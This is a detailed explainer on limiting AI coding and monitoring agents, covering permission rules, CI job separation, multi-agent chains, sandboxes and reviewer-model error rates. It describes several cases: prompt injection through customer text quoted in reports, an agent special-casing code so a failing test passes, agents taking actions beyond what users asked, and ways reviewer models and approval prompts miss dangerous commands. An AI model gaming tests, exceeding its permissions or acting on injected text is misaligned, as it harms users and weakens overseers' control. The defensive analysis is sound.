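Moving the rules into the command that starts the agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because that command is usually in a workflow file that is also in the repository. Someone has to control who may change this file and which version the pipeline uses. GitHub Agentic Workflows computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the workflow's settings when it compiles them, and checks it before running the workflow. This can reveal that someone raised a cap or removed a filter without recompiling. People still have to review changes to the settings, because the check doesn't assess whether a properly compiled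 change was wise.

### A configuration for repairing a failing test

Suppose one of the shop's tests checks that two €10 items with 20% tax total €24, but the code taxes only the first item and returns €22. To fix this, the agent needs to read the project, edit the code in `src` and run the tests. It doesn't need to edit the tests or upload anything, and it doesn't need to install packages because the pipeline does that before the agent starts.

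With Claude Code's documented options, the command could be:

```bash
claude --bare -p "The checkout test fails. Fix the code in src." \
  --setting-sources user \
  --permission-mode dontAsk \
  --allowedTools "Edit(src/**),Bash(npm test *)" \
  --disallowedTools "Edit(test/**),Edit(package.json)" \
  --output-format stream-json --verbose
```

The first two lines keep the project from supplying settings. The allow rule for the tests ends in an asterisk so that the agent can run a single test by name. A stricter rule would add little protection, since the tests can already run any code. The deny rules block calls that `dontAsk` mode would refuse anyway, but they would still protect the tests if someone later switched to a mode that accepts edits. The last line makes Claude Code report refused calls.

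| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reads `test/checkout.test.js` | Allowed | Reads in the working directory need no entry. |
| Claude runs `npm test` | Allowed | An allow rule matches. |
| Claude edits `src/checkout.js` | Allowed | An allow rule matches. |
| Claude changes the expected total to €22 | Refused | A deny rule protects the tests. |
| Claude runs `npm install` to add a package | Refused | No rule matches, and nobody can approve it. |
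| Claude runs `git push` | Refused | No rule matches, and nobody can approve it. |
| The test program changes a file in `test` | Not checked | The rules don't apply to programs that a permitted command starts. |

The fourth row stops the agent from changing the test to match the faulty code. The agent could still add a line to `src/checkout.js` that returns €24 whenever an order has two items. The test would then pass, but most two-item orders would be charged the wrong amount. No permission rule could distinguish this edit from a real repair.

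If the correct repair needs a new package, the refusal in the fifth row means the agent lacks a permission it needs. The team could let the agent run `npm install`, but then the machine would need access to a package registry while the agent was working. Or a person could add the package and restart the run, which is slower but keeps the network closed.

The last row shows why the rest of the pipeline can't rely on the agent's machine after the tests have run. The pipeline can divide the work among three jobs, each on its own machine. This outline shows their order and permissions, without the individual steps:

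```yaml
jobs:
  repair:     # runs the agent and saves its changes as a patch
    permissions:
      contents: read
  verify:     # applies the patch to a fresh copy and runs the tests
    needs: repair
    permissions:
      contents: read
  propose:    # checks the patch and opens a pull request
    needs: verify
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
```

A patch is a text file that lists changes to other files. The `verify` job reruns the tests because a program on the first machine could have altered the tests or the software that runs them. The `propose` job rejects any patch that changes a file outside `src`. Because this job has write permission, it never runs the project's code. In OpenAI's sample, by contrast, the same job runs the tests and opens the pull request.

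Claude Code still needs network access to contact Anthropic's model. Once the packages are installed, a firewall around the first machine can block all other addresses. In `--bare` mode, Claude Code gets its key for the model from an environment variable or a helper program, and a test program might be able to get the key too. GitHub avoids this by keeping the key in a separate container. A team without such a container can use a key used only for this pipeline, with a low spending limit.

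A developer then reads the pull request and can merge it if it corrects the tax on every item, but has to notice if it contains the special case for two items. The special case is easier to notice in a short patch, which is a practical reason to confine the agent to `src`, even though the code it writes there can do anything the machine permits.

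## How do the two sets of limits differ, and what happens when the agents are connected?

The two agents' limits differ mostly because an agent that monitors production works alongside a live system, while an agent in a CI pipeline works on a copy of the code.

| | Production monitoring | CI pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| **Operations needed** | Read logs, events and measurements; open a ticket | Read and edit code, run programs, propose a change |
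| **Can damage be undone?** | Often not, if the agent can make changes | Usually, except for a leaked secret |
| **Where outsiders' text comes in** | Logs and records that include what customers typed | Issues, pull requests, packages and the code itself |
| **Secrets in reach** | Stored passwords and customer data | Access tokens and the key for the model |
| **Person present** | Sometimes an engineer asking questions, sometimes nobody | Usually nobody during the run, but someone may review the result |
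| **Main protection** | The credential's rights on the monitored system | The limits on the machine, and a separate step that accepts the change |

How much an operator can allow depends mostly on whether damage can be undone. If a monitoring agent wrongly restarts the checkout, customers who are paying may give up, and those sales are lost. The operator therefore has good reason to refuse changes in advance, even if some outages last longer. If a CI agent ruins a file, the team discards the copy and runs the job again. But if the agent leaks a password, rejecting its change doesn't make the password secret again.

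The monitored system can distinguish a query from a deletion, so the main protection can be the permissions on the agent's account, whereas in CI a single permitted test command can run any code, so the limit has to be on the machine. Copying a setup from one setting to the other works badly. A sandboxed monitoring agent that connects to the cluster with an administrator's account can still delete every pod, and a CI agent that can only read can't test a repair.

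### One fault, from the logs to the live shop

Suppose the online shop's checkout starts failing for some customers after a new release. The repair takes four steps:

1. The monitoring agent reads the logs and finds that every failed order has an empty phone-number field. The new release removes spaces from phone numbers, and the code crashes when there is no number. The agent opens an issue that describes this cause.
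2. The CI agent reads the issue, edits `src/checkout.js` to skip empty phone numbers, runs the tests and proposes the change in a pull request.
3. A developer reads the pull request and merges it into the main branch, the version of the code that the shop releases.
4. The pipeline deploys the main branch to production, and the checkout works again.

| Participant | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
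| Monitoring agent | Production logs, release history | Issues |
| CI agent | Issues, code | Its own copy of the code, pull requests |
| Developer | All of the above | The main branch |
| Deployment pipeline | The main branch | Production |

Together, the agents can affect production whenever the developer accepts what they propose, even though neither may change production or the main branch. With GitHub's staged writes, the CI agent wouldn't open the pull request itself. But the monitoring agent's report determined what the CI agent changed, and the changed code now processes every order. Someone who reviewed only one of the agents could reasonably conclude that it can't affect the live shop.

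Companies already sell most of this chain. In *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent*, Jain (2025) writes for Microsoft that teams can assign the agent's incident reports to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which "automatically creates pull requests and merges validated fixes". But GitHub states in its documentation, as of June 2026, that a person must review and merge the agent's pull requests. On its product page, as of September, Microsoft claims only that Copilot proposes patches.

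### Measuring permissions across several agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding such combinations. Least privilege concerns what one identity can access, while least autonomy also counts what an agent might bring about through other agents.

The method places every resource in a tree of the organisation's units. For actions a and b on two different resources, it defines a distance, which Parisel calls the blast radius:

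d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have distance 0.

Suppose the shop's tree has two units below the company: Production, which contains the logs and the checkout service, and Development, which contains the issues, the pull requests and the main branch. With F = 1, two resources in Development are 2^−3 = 1/8 apart, and a resource in Development is 2^−1 = 1/2 away from one in Production.

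The method then looks for agents that can influence each other. Agent U can influence agent V if U may write something that V may read, or if the two can communicate directly. For a shared resource, the strength of the influence is the largest distance between anything U may write and anything V may read. For direct communication, it is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. If the strength reaches a threshold θ, which the security team chooses, the method draws an arrow from U to V. The effective autonomy of U is

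E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …,

where A(U) is the set of actions U may perform itself, and V₁, V₂ and so on are all the agents that U can reach by following arrows.

For the checkout, we set θ to 0 and count the deployment pipeline as an agent. If software merges the pull requests, we count that software as an agent too.

| Who merges | Arrows in the chain | Effective autonomy of the monitoring agent |
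|---|---|---|
| A developer | Monitoring → CI | Read logs, write issues, read code, propose changes |
| Software | Monitoring → CI → merging → deployment | All of these, plus change the main branch and update the live checkout |

When a developer is involved, the chain breaks because the pipeline reads only the main branch, which neither agent can write to. This assumes the developer makes a real decision about what to approve. A developer who approved everything would have to be included in the graph too.

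Parisel's system passes as a whole if it meets three conditions:

- No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a fixed budget.
- The security team has authorised every arrow.
- No two agents meet the definition of "collusion", which doesn't require intent. An agent meets it by influencing another agent whose access it can approve, or by influencing the agent that approves its own access. It also applies if influence connects areas that the company's policy keeps separate.

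The version with merging software can fail the last condition, because the CI agent writes the material the software uses to decide whether to approve. The version with a developer also fails if the policy keeps Production and Development separate, because the monitoring agent reads from Production and influences an agent in Development. A failure is therefore a reason to review the setup but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

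The checkout also shows two weaknesses in the distances. The merging software reads only pull requests, which are the only shared resource that the CI agent writes, so the CI agent's influence on it has strength 0. Any threshold θ above 0 removes that arrow from the graph, and with it the path to production. Agents with narrow permissions are therefore the easiest to miss. Parisel leaves such local interactions to other controls, but an operator who wants to find the whole chain should set θ to 0 or record the agents as communicating directly. The second weakness is that the distance is the same whether an action reads or writes. The monitoring agent already reads from Production and writes in Development, so its largest distance is 1/2 whoever merges. To see the difference, the operator has to compare the lists of actions, as in the table.

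Parisel proves that lowering θ, or adding agents to a group, never removes a finding of collusion. In the paper's example, an invented company with ten agents, two pairs meet the definition of collusion even though each agent stays within its own budget. Parisel did not test the method on a real deployment, and leaves the choice of thresholds and the accuracy of the findings to future work. The model also omits time and conditional approvals, so it can't represent a rule such as "merge automatically unless the change affects payments".

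*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to existing products. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies the smallest group of people and models that could bring about each one in 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. When Codex asks for approval, its main model can bring about 53% of the outcomes alone, and with full access it can bring about all of them. Full access raises the total that the whole system can achieve only from 597 outcomes to 599, so its main effect is to remove the need for a second participant.

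Chen and colleagues also distinguish an added agent that must take part from one that can act independently. Codex can start helper agents with the same permissions as the main agent, and these add no check. Adding a monitoring agent to a CI agent likewise doesn't make either one a check on the other. The count includes every reviewer as a separate participant, however careless or similar to the others, and this limitation matters for merging.

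### Keeping the merge independent

The merge has to be outside both agents' control, because the pipeline deploys whatever is on the main branch without further review. A team could instead put an independent approval step just before deployment, but it needs one somewhere between the CI agent's proposal and production.

GitHub enforces part of this. As of June 2026, its Copilot agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either. If a schedule or an event started the agent, this restriction applies to whoever set up the automation. GitHub says another reviewer has to approve the change if the project requires approval.

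These rules determine who decides, but not what information the decision is based on. If the developer reads only the issue and the patch, the two may agree and both be wrong. For example, the fault might be in the address form, and the phone field might be empty only because the same customers tend to skip it. The patch would then match the issue without fixing the fault. The developer can check for this by reading the logs directly or by placing a test order with an address and no phone number.

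Some evidence also supports reviewing the agents' work together. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on contributions that were acceptable separately but allowed a forbidden use when combined. Reviewing the combined result cut the share of forbidden uses that got through from 86% to zero, without blocking permitted uses. For the checkout, that would mean showing the developer the log evidence, the report and the patch side by side.

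The separation can also fail before the merge. A new pull request often starts the project's automated jobs, which run the proposed code and may have access to secrets. When Copilot wrote the code, GitHub by default makes these jobs wait until a person approves them. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators have been able since March to remove that wait and get test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. If those secrets include a deployment credential, the code could affect production without anyone merging it.

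### Merging without a person

Several companies now offer to automate the approval. Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (March 2026) described two agents from Cursor, a maker of coding tools. One investigates an incident in the logs and proposes a fix, and the other approves pull requests that it rates as low risk. A team that used both could have one agent approve the other's fix.

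GitHub moved in the same direction in September, when it announced that administrators can let Copilot's reviewer give an approval that counts towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new changes cancel the approval. In August, GitHub (2026) had already extended the reviewer to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Together, the two changes appear to let Copilot supply a required approval for code it wrote.

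Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), one part repairs failing checks and another approves changes under a policy the team writes in plain language. If GitHub's automatic merging is on, a change can reach the main branch without human involvement. Anthropic reports that pull requests merged by its Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September, and that the proportion later reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and an unreverted change may still be faulty.

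Automatic merging could end the checkout failure at 3 a.m. without waking a developer. But it also removes the developer's review, the only step that could reject the repair for a reason that neither the tests nor the reviewing model covers. The reviewing model also reads text that the CI agent wrote, so a misleading explanation could affect both the repair and its approval. A model that can only block changes avoids this problem because a person still has to accept what it lets through. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes reviewing models that approve clean code and block changes with serious problems.

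A team that wants some automatic merging can limit it to certain file paths. For example, it might let a model approve changes to the help pages but require a person to approve changes to `src/checkout.js`. Anthropic's approval policy is a file in the repository, so a person should also approve changes to that file. Otherwise the CI agent could propose a looser policy, and the software might approve it.

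The separation disappears when one agent does everything. Ulrich, in *How a beagle-shaped AI agent ships code to madewithvuejs.com*, describes an agent that two people use to help run a website (as of October 2026). It has read-only access to production errors and logs, but it can still change production because it can merge code and every push deploys immediately. The agent runs all the tests before deploying and checks the live site afterwards, yet two bugs got through in one release. The owners of a small site that lists software projects may reasonably accept this risk, but a shop that takes payments has more to lose.

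### What the CI agent should believe

The monitoring agent's report can include text from outside the company. For example, a failed order may contain a customer's delivery note, which the agent may quote in the issue. If the CI agent, which has permission to edit code, treats the issue as trusted instructions, it can follow a prompt injection in that note.

Filtering comments by author doesn't solve this problem. GitHub hides comments by people without write access from its Copilot agent, which blocks strangers who comment directly. But the monitoring agent needs an account to post its report, and if that account has write access, the filter lets through any customer text in the report.

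*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure. A person asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the payment system accepts the finance agent's valid credential. Similarly, the monitoring agent's read-only limit doesn't apply to what the CI agent does with its report, because the CI agent acts under its own, wider permissions.

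Formal models suggest that such failures are common where agent systems connect. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) checked 43 security requirements in eight models of connected protocols and found ways to violate 30 of them. In one case, unfiltered tool output led to an agent receiving more authority than it was originally granted, with no complete record of how. These are possible failures in models, so they don't show how often real systems fail.

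The team can reduce the risk by having the monitoring agent fill in fixed fields, such as the error code, the function that failed and the release number. Software can check each value before the CI agent reads it, and the quoted log lines can stay in the monitoring system for the developer to read. The CI agent then loses some useful explanation and may take longer to find the fault. It should also keep its own limits, so that it can't change the deployment settings even if a report contains an instruction to do so.

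The developer's control over the merge doesn't protect confidentiality, because the information has already left the monitoring system by then. If the monitoring agent copies a customer's phone number into the issue and the CI agent uses it in a test, everyone who can read the pull request can see the number before the developer decides whether to merge. The team has to remove such data before the report leaves the monitoring system.

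## How do allowlists compare with roles, approval prompts, sandboxes and model review?

Besides allowlists, companies limit agents with roles, approval prompts, sandboxes and reviewer models, and most products combine several of these. Each control can mistakenly let a harmful action run (a false approval) or block a harmless one (a false refusal).

| Control | What it decides | Who decides | When | Typical errors |
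|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Whether a call matches a permitted pattern | The author of the rules | Before the session | Permits a listed command with a harmful effect; refuses a harmless variant |
| Role | Which operations an identity may perform | An administrator | Before the session, often for months | Permits more than the current task needs; refuses an unusual but legitimate task |
| Approval prompt | Whether this action may run | A person | Just before the action | Permits what a tired person didn't read |
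| Sandbox | Which files and addresses a process can reach | The operator sets the limits and the operating system applies them | At each access | Permits damage inside the limits; refuses harmless access outside them |
| Reviewer model | Whether this action fits the user's request | A second model | Just before the action | Misjudges what the user agreed to |

### Roles

A role attaches permissions to an identity, as Kubernetes' `view` role does for a service account. GitLab uses roles to control agents' tools in a beta feature that sorts the tools into Read, Write and Delete. As of June 2026, GitLab chooses one of three modes based on the user's role and the tool's category. Always Allow runs the tool silently, Always Ask shows the user a card describing the action, and Always Deny hides the tool from the agent.

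In GitLab, the owner of a group of projects can set the mode for each tool, and a project's maintainers can make it stricter but not looser. If GitLab repeatedly fails to look up the rules, the agent gets no tools. The documentation is inconsistent about tools that have no rule. In one passage they follow the default for their category, which for writes is to ask first, and in another they default to Always Allow. An administrator can avoid this ambiguity by setting a tool's mode explicitly.

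Roles are easy to manage because one decision covers many people and tasks. When a developer leaves the payments team, an administrator changes one role instead of editing a list in every repository. But a role doesn't change with the task. In the terms used earlier, A stays fixed for months while N changes with each request.

### Approval prompts

A person who approves each action can use knowledge that no rule contains, for example that a colleague is still working on a branch. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running.

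Many approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

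Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine a whole plan more closely than a single command.

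To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

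*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in a different kind of approval, people's reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the study had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

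Tired users also change their settings. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, often one that covered any Python or Node program. A "don't ask again" button treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, which Salerno and colleagues advise against because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

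### Sandboxes

A program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the operating system can block the request. A sandbox uses this step to set limits that apply regardless of how a command is written. Codex uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the computer, and seccomp, which limits the requests the process can make to the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that a command starts, such as `git` or a test runner, inherit the same limits.

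A check on a command's text gives the same answer wherever the command runs, even if its effects differ. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent running `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the project. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` deletes. In one workspace it deletes only the `build` folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history.

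Codex's default sandbox would prevent part of this damage. As of June 2026, it keeps `.git` read-only but leaves the rest of the workspace writable, so the source code would be lost but the Git history would survive. The operating system restricts writes by a file's location, regardless of whether the user wants to keep the file. Network limits are also coarse. If the operator permits a code-hosting site by domain name, the agent's programs can reach strangers' projects there as well as the company's own.

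Sandboxes also block a lot of harmless work, such as downloading a package or reading a web page. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Some products therefore allow exceptions. By default, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, and an allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict setting disables these retries.

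### Reviewer models

A reviewer model reads the proposed action and judges whether the user would want it. In Claude Code's auto mode, permission rules apply first, and reads and ordinary edits in the project skip the review. Most other actions go to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. In Anthropic's March design, a fast filter first answered yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and the model then reasoned at length only about the actions the filter had flagged.

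In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous "overeager" actions that got through, where the agent had exceeded what the user asked for, from 6.6% to 17%.

Claude Code shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also has less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

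Codex's reviewer receives more information, including tool results and the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives the reviewer context, but may also include text written by an attacker.

OpenAI calls this feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays in place and the reviewer only decides on requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

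The makers have published these error rates for their own reviewers:

| Reviewer | Sample | Published | False approvals | False refusals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | March 2026 | – | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | March 2026 | 17% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | March 2026 | 5.7% | – | Anthropic |
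| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | August 2026 | 11% | – | Anthropic |
| Codex | Requests that users had approved; sample size not given | April 2026 | – | 0.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | April 2026 | 9.7% | – | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three types | April 2026 | 0.7% | – | Trębacz and colleagues |

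The samples differ too much to compare the products. The 17% comes from real cases, but only 52 of them. If it represents nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 0.9% is reliable only if users were right to approve every request in the sample, which the evidence on fatigue makes doubtful. For prompt injection, Codex's rate of false approvals rises to 9.8% when the sample includes deletions and tampering, although OpenAI considers many of those misses minor.

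Even when a classifier has a low rate of false refusals, most of the calls it blocks can be harmless, because dangerous calls are rare. If ten of every 10,000 calls were dangerous, a classifier with Anthropic's March rates would block about eight of the ten and about 40 harmless calls.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so this result is weak evidence about the classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about review, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent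 had full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review.

Wu and colleagues tested six existing review systems independently of their makers. On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of risky development requests, between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a program that the command started, between 35.3% and 94.1% did. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but the test used an OpenAI model as its classifier and a third company's model as the agent, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

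Caper, the researchers' own system, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what happened to the files. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% and 7.8% on the two sets, and Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that used identical commands. The method works for local changes, but Caper has to cut off outside network access because it can't take back data that has already been sent out.

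### Claude Code's change of default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewer as an optional preview. By default, Claude Code still asked a person about every file write and shell command. On August 14, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on several of its plans. As of late November, Anthropic's documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, though users and administrators can change it. Sessions fall back to Manual mode where auto mode isn't available.

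Non-interactive runs still start in Manual mode, so the same rule file can have different results in a pipeline and in an interactive session. No rule in the earlier example covers `mkdir reports`. An interactive session now sends the command to the classifier, which allows local file operations by default, while a pipeline blocks it. An operator who left a command off the list to get an approval prompt now needs an explicit ask rule, which still causes a prompt in auto mode.

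Anthropic justified the change with the tester study and with real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

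### One action under five controls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the shop's tax calculation and doesn't mention uploading the result. The agent fixes it and requests `git push origin fix-tax`, which sends a new branch to the shared server. The table also covers two variants, one where the developer has said "don't push yet" and another where the agent adds `--force`, which can overwrite work already on the server.

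| Control | Ordinary push | After "don't push yet" | With `--force` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist containing that exact command, in `dontAsk` mode | Runs | Runs | Refuses |
| GitLab's default modes, if an agent tool does the push | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Approval prompt | The person decides | The person decides and may remember | The person decides but has to notice the option |
| Codex's default sandbox, with no approval to leave it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
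| Claude Code's auto mode, with no rule about pushes | Should run | Should block | Should block |

The allowlist checks only the command, not what the developer said. It blocks the forced push only because the entry is exact, and `Bash(git push *)` would allow all three pushes. GitLab's modes treat a push as a write, whatever its purpose. The sandbox would block the commit first, because committing writes to `.git`, and it would also block the push, which needs the network. If the operator allows network access to the server, the sandbox can't distinguish one push from another.

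Only the reviewer is designed to treat the three cases differently, and the table uses "should" because a model makes the decision. That model looks for the developer's instruction in the conversation each time it decides. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the instruction no longer has an effect. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

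The maker can also change what the reviewer permits. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions its classifier blocked. By late November, the default rules allowed a push to any branch of the current repository, including main, although the classifier still checks the content and looks separately at branches with names such as `production`. The shop's pipeline deploys the main branch, so a team that relied on the March behaviour could have lost a check on its live checkout without changing any settings.

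### Fixed rules or judgement

People can predict and test what fixed rules will do, and can show an auditor which entry allowed a call. Trębacz and colleagues concede that auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and their testers found cases where someone could mislead it into approving a command.

Supporters of reviewer models can answer that an allowlist rule predictably matches the text of a command but doesn't check what the command will do. An entry for `make clean` allows the command whether it deletes old build files or the source code. People also add broad entries to their lists. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything. This argument is strong against lists that individuals build up as they work, but weaker against a short list that an administrator maintains. Anyone can search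 such a list for broad entries, while a reviewer model's recurring errors appear only in tests or after an accident.

One objection to fixed rules is that they ignore purpose and context. Deleting a branch may be what the developer asked for, or it may destroy a colleague's work, and the commands can look alike. Lists of approved commands also take effort to maintain. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health describes a tedious cycle of curating the list by hand and watching the software reject piped commands.

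But a model reviewer can misread the context. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a forced push. A deny rule avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, bears on who should write the rules. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote about the consequences they would accept blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. The participants weren't administrators with a tested list of commands, so the result doesn't count against allowlists in general, but it suggests that users are poor at foreseeing what they will want to forbid.

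Fixed rules work well for blocking actions that are never acceptable in a given setting, such as a force push to the main branch, and for allowing routine actions whose effects the operator knows. Model review is more useful for the varied actions in between, provided the team can repair the damage when the reviewer occasionally misses a harmful action.

### Which combinations help

A second check is most useful when it relies on different information. In the tester study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the people caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, close to the actual 110. The people added little mainly because they missed so many dangerous commands. A rested engineer who reads one prompt a day might add far more.

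Checks that rely on the same text can also miss the same dangers. An approval prompt, an allowlist and a text-based reviewer all receive `make clean && make`, but that text doesn't show what the Makefile deletes. Wu and colleagues found that text-based reviewers tended to block both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Adding another reviewer of the same kind would increase refusals without identifying which commands were dangerous. A sandbox or a trial run adds the missing information because it deals with what the program does.

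Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox restrict different ways of accessing the same files. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the built-in tool for reading files. Permission rules cover that tool, but they don't apply when a script opens a file itself. To keep an agent away from a password file, the operator has to block it in both the permission rules and the sandbox settings.

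Some combinations are weaker than they look because one control bypasses another. In Claude Code, an allow rule for `git push origin fix-tax` takes effect before the classifier checks the call, so the developer's instruction "don't push yet" no longer blocks it. In Codex, an `allow` rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without going to the reviewer. OpenAI warns that broad rules can remove the boundary that auto-review is meant to protect.

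OpenAI's setup, as the company described it in May 2026, avoids some of this by using each control for a different purpose. Administrators require the sandbox, and users can't override that requirement. A network policy permits expected sites, blocks a site for sharing pasted text, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The reviewer handles requests to exceed these limits, and narrow rules exempt common commands from review. A push to a server that isn't on the permitted list would therefore go to the reviewer unless a rule exempted it.

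The most important addition for the shop is to protect the main branch on the server, so that the agent's account can't change it even when a rule is too broad or the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer can then decide about pushes to other branches, where a mistake usually leaves only an unwanted branch that someone can delete. If that branch contains a password, the team would also have to replace the password.

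## Can permissions be fitted to each task automatically?

A model can write a separate set of permissions for each task. In published tests, these permissions block most attacks, but they also block much of the agent's legitimate work when the task is long or the tools are unfamiliar. Researchers keep working on the idea because a fixed list of permissions gets looser with every task it has to cover.

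### The excess in a shared list

Suppose one agent does n tasks, and task i needs the set of operations Nᵢ. A single list that lets every task finish must contain the union

U = N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ.

While the agent works on task i, its excess permission is therefore at least

U − Nᵢ.

The online shop's agent might have these three tasks:

| Task | Operations needed | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
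| Investigate a failing checkout | Read logs, read performance figures, read release history, open a ticket | 4 | 4 |
| Refund an order | Read customer records, issue a refund, send an email | 3 | 5 |
| Restart a service after a release | Read release history, read performance figures, restart the service | 3 | 5 |

The tasks' needs add up to ten operations, but two operations appear twice, so the union has eight. An agent investigating the checkout can also issue refunds, and text hidden in a log entry might cause it to do so. An administrator who reviews the list for unused entries won't find any, because every entry is necessary for some task.

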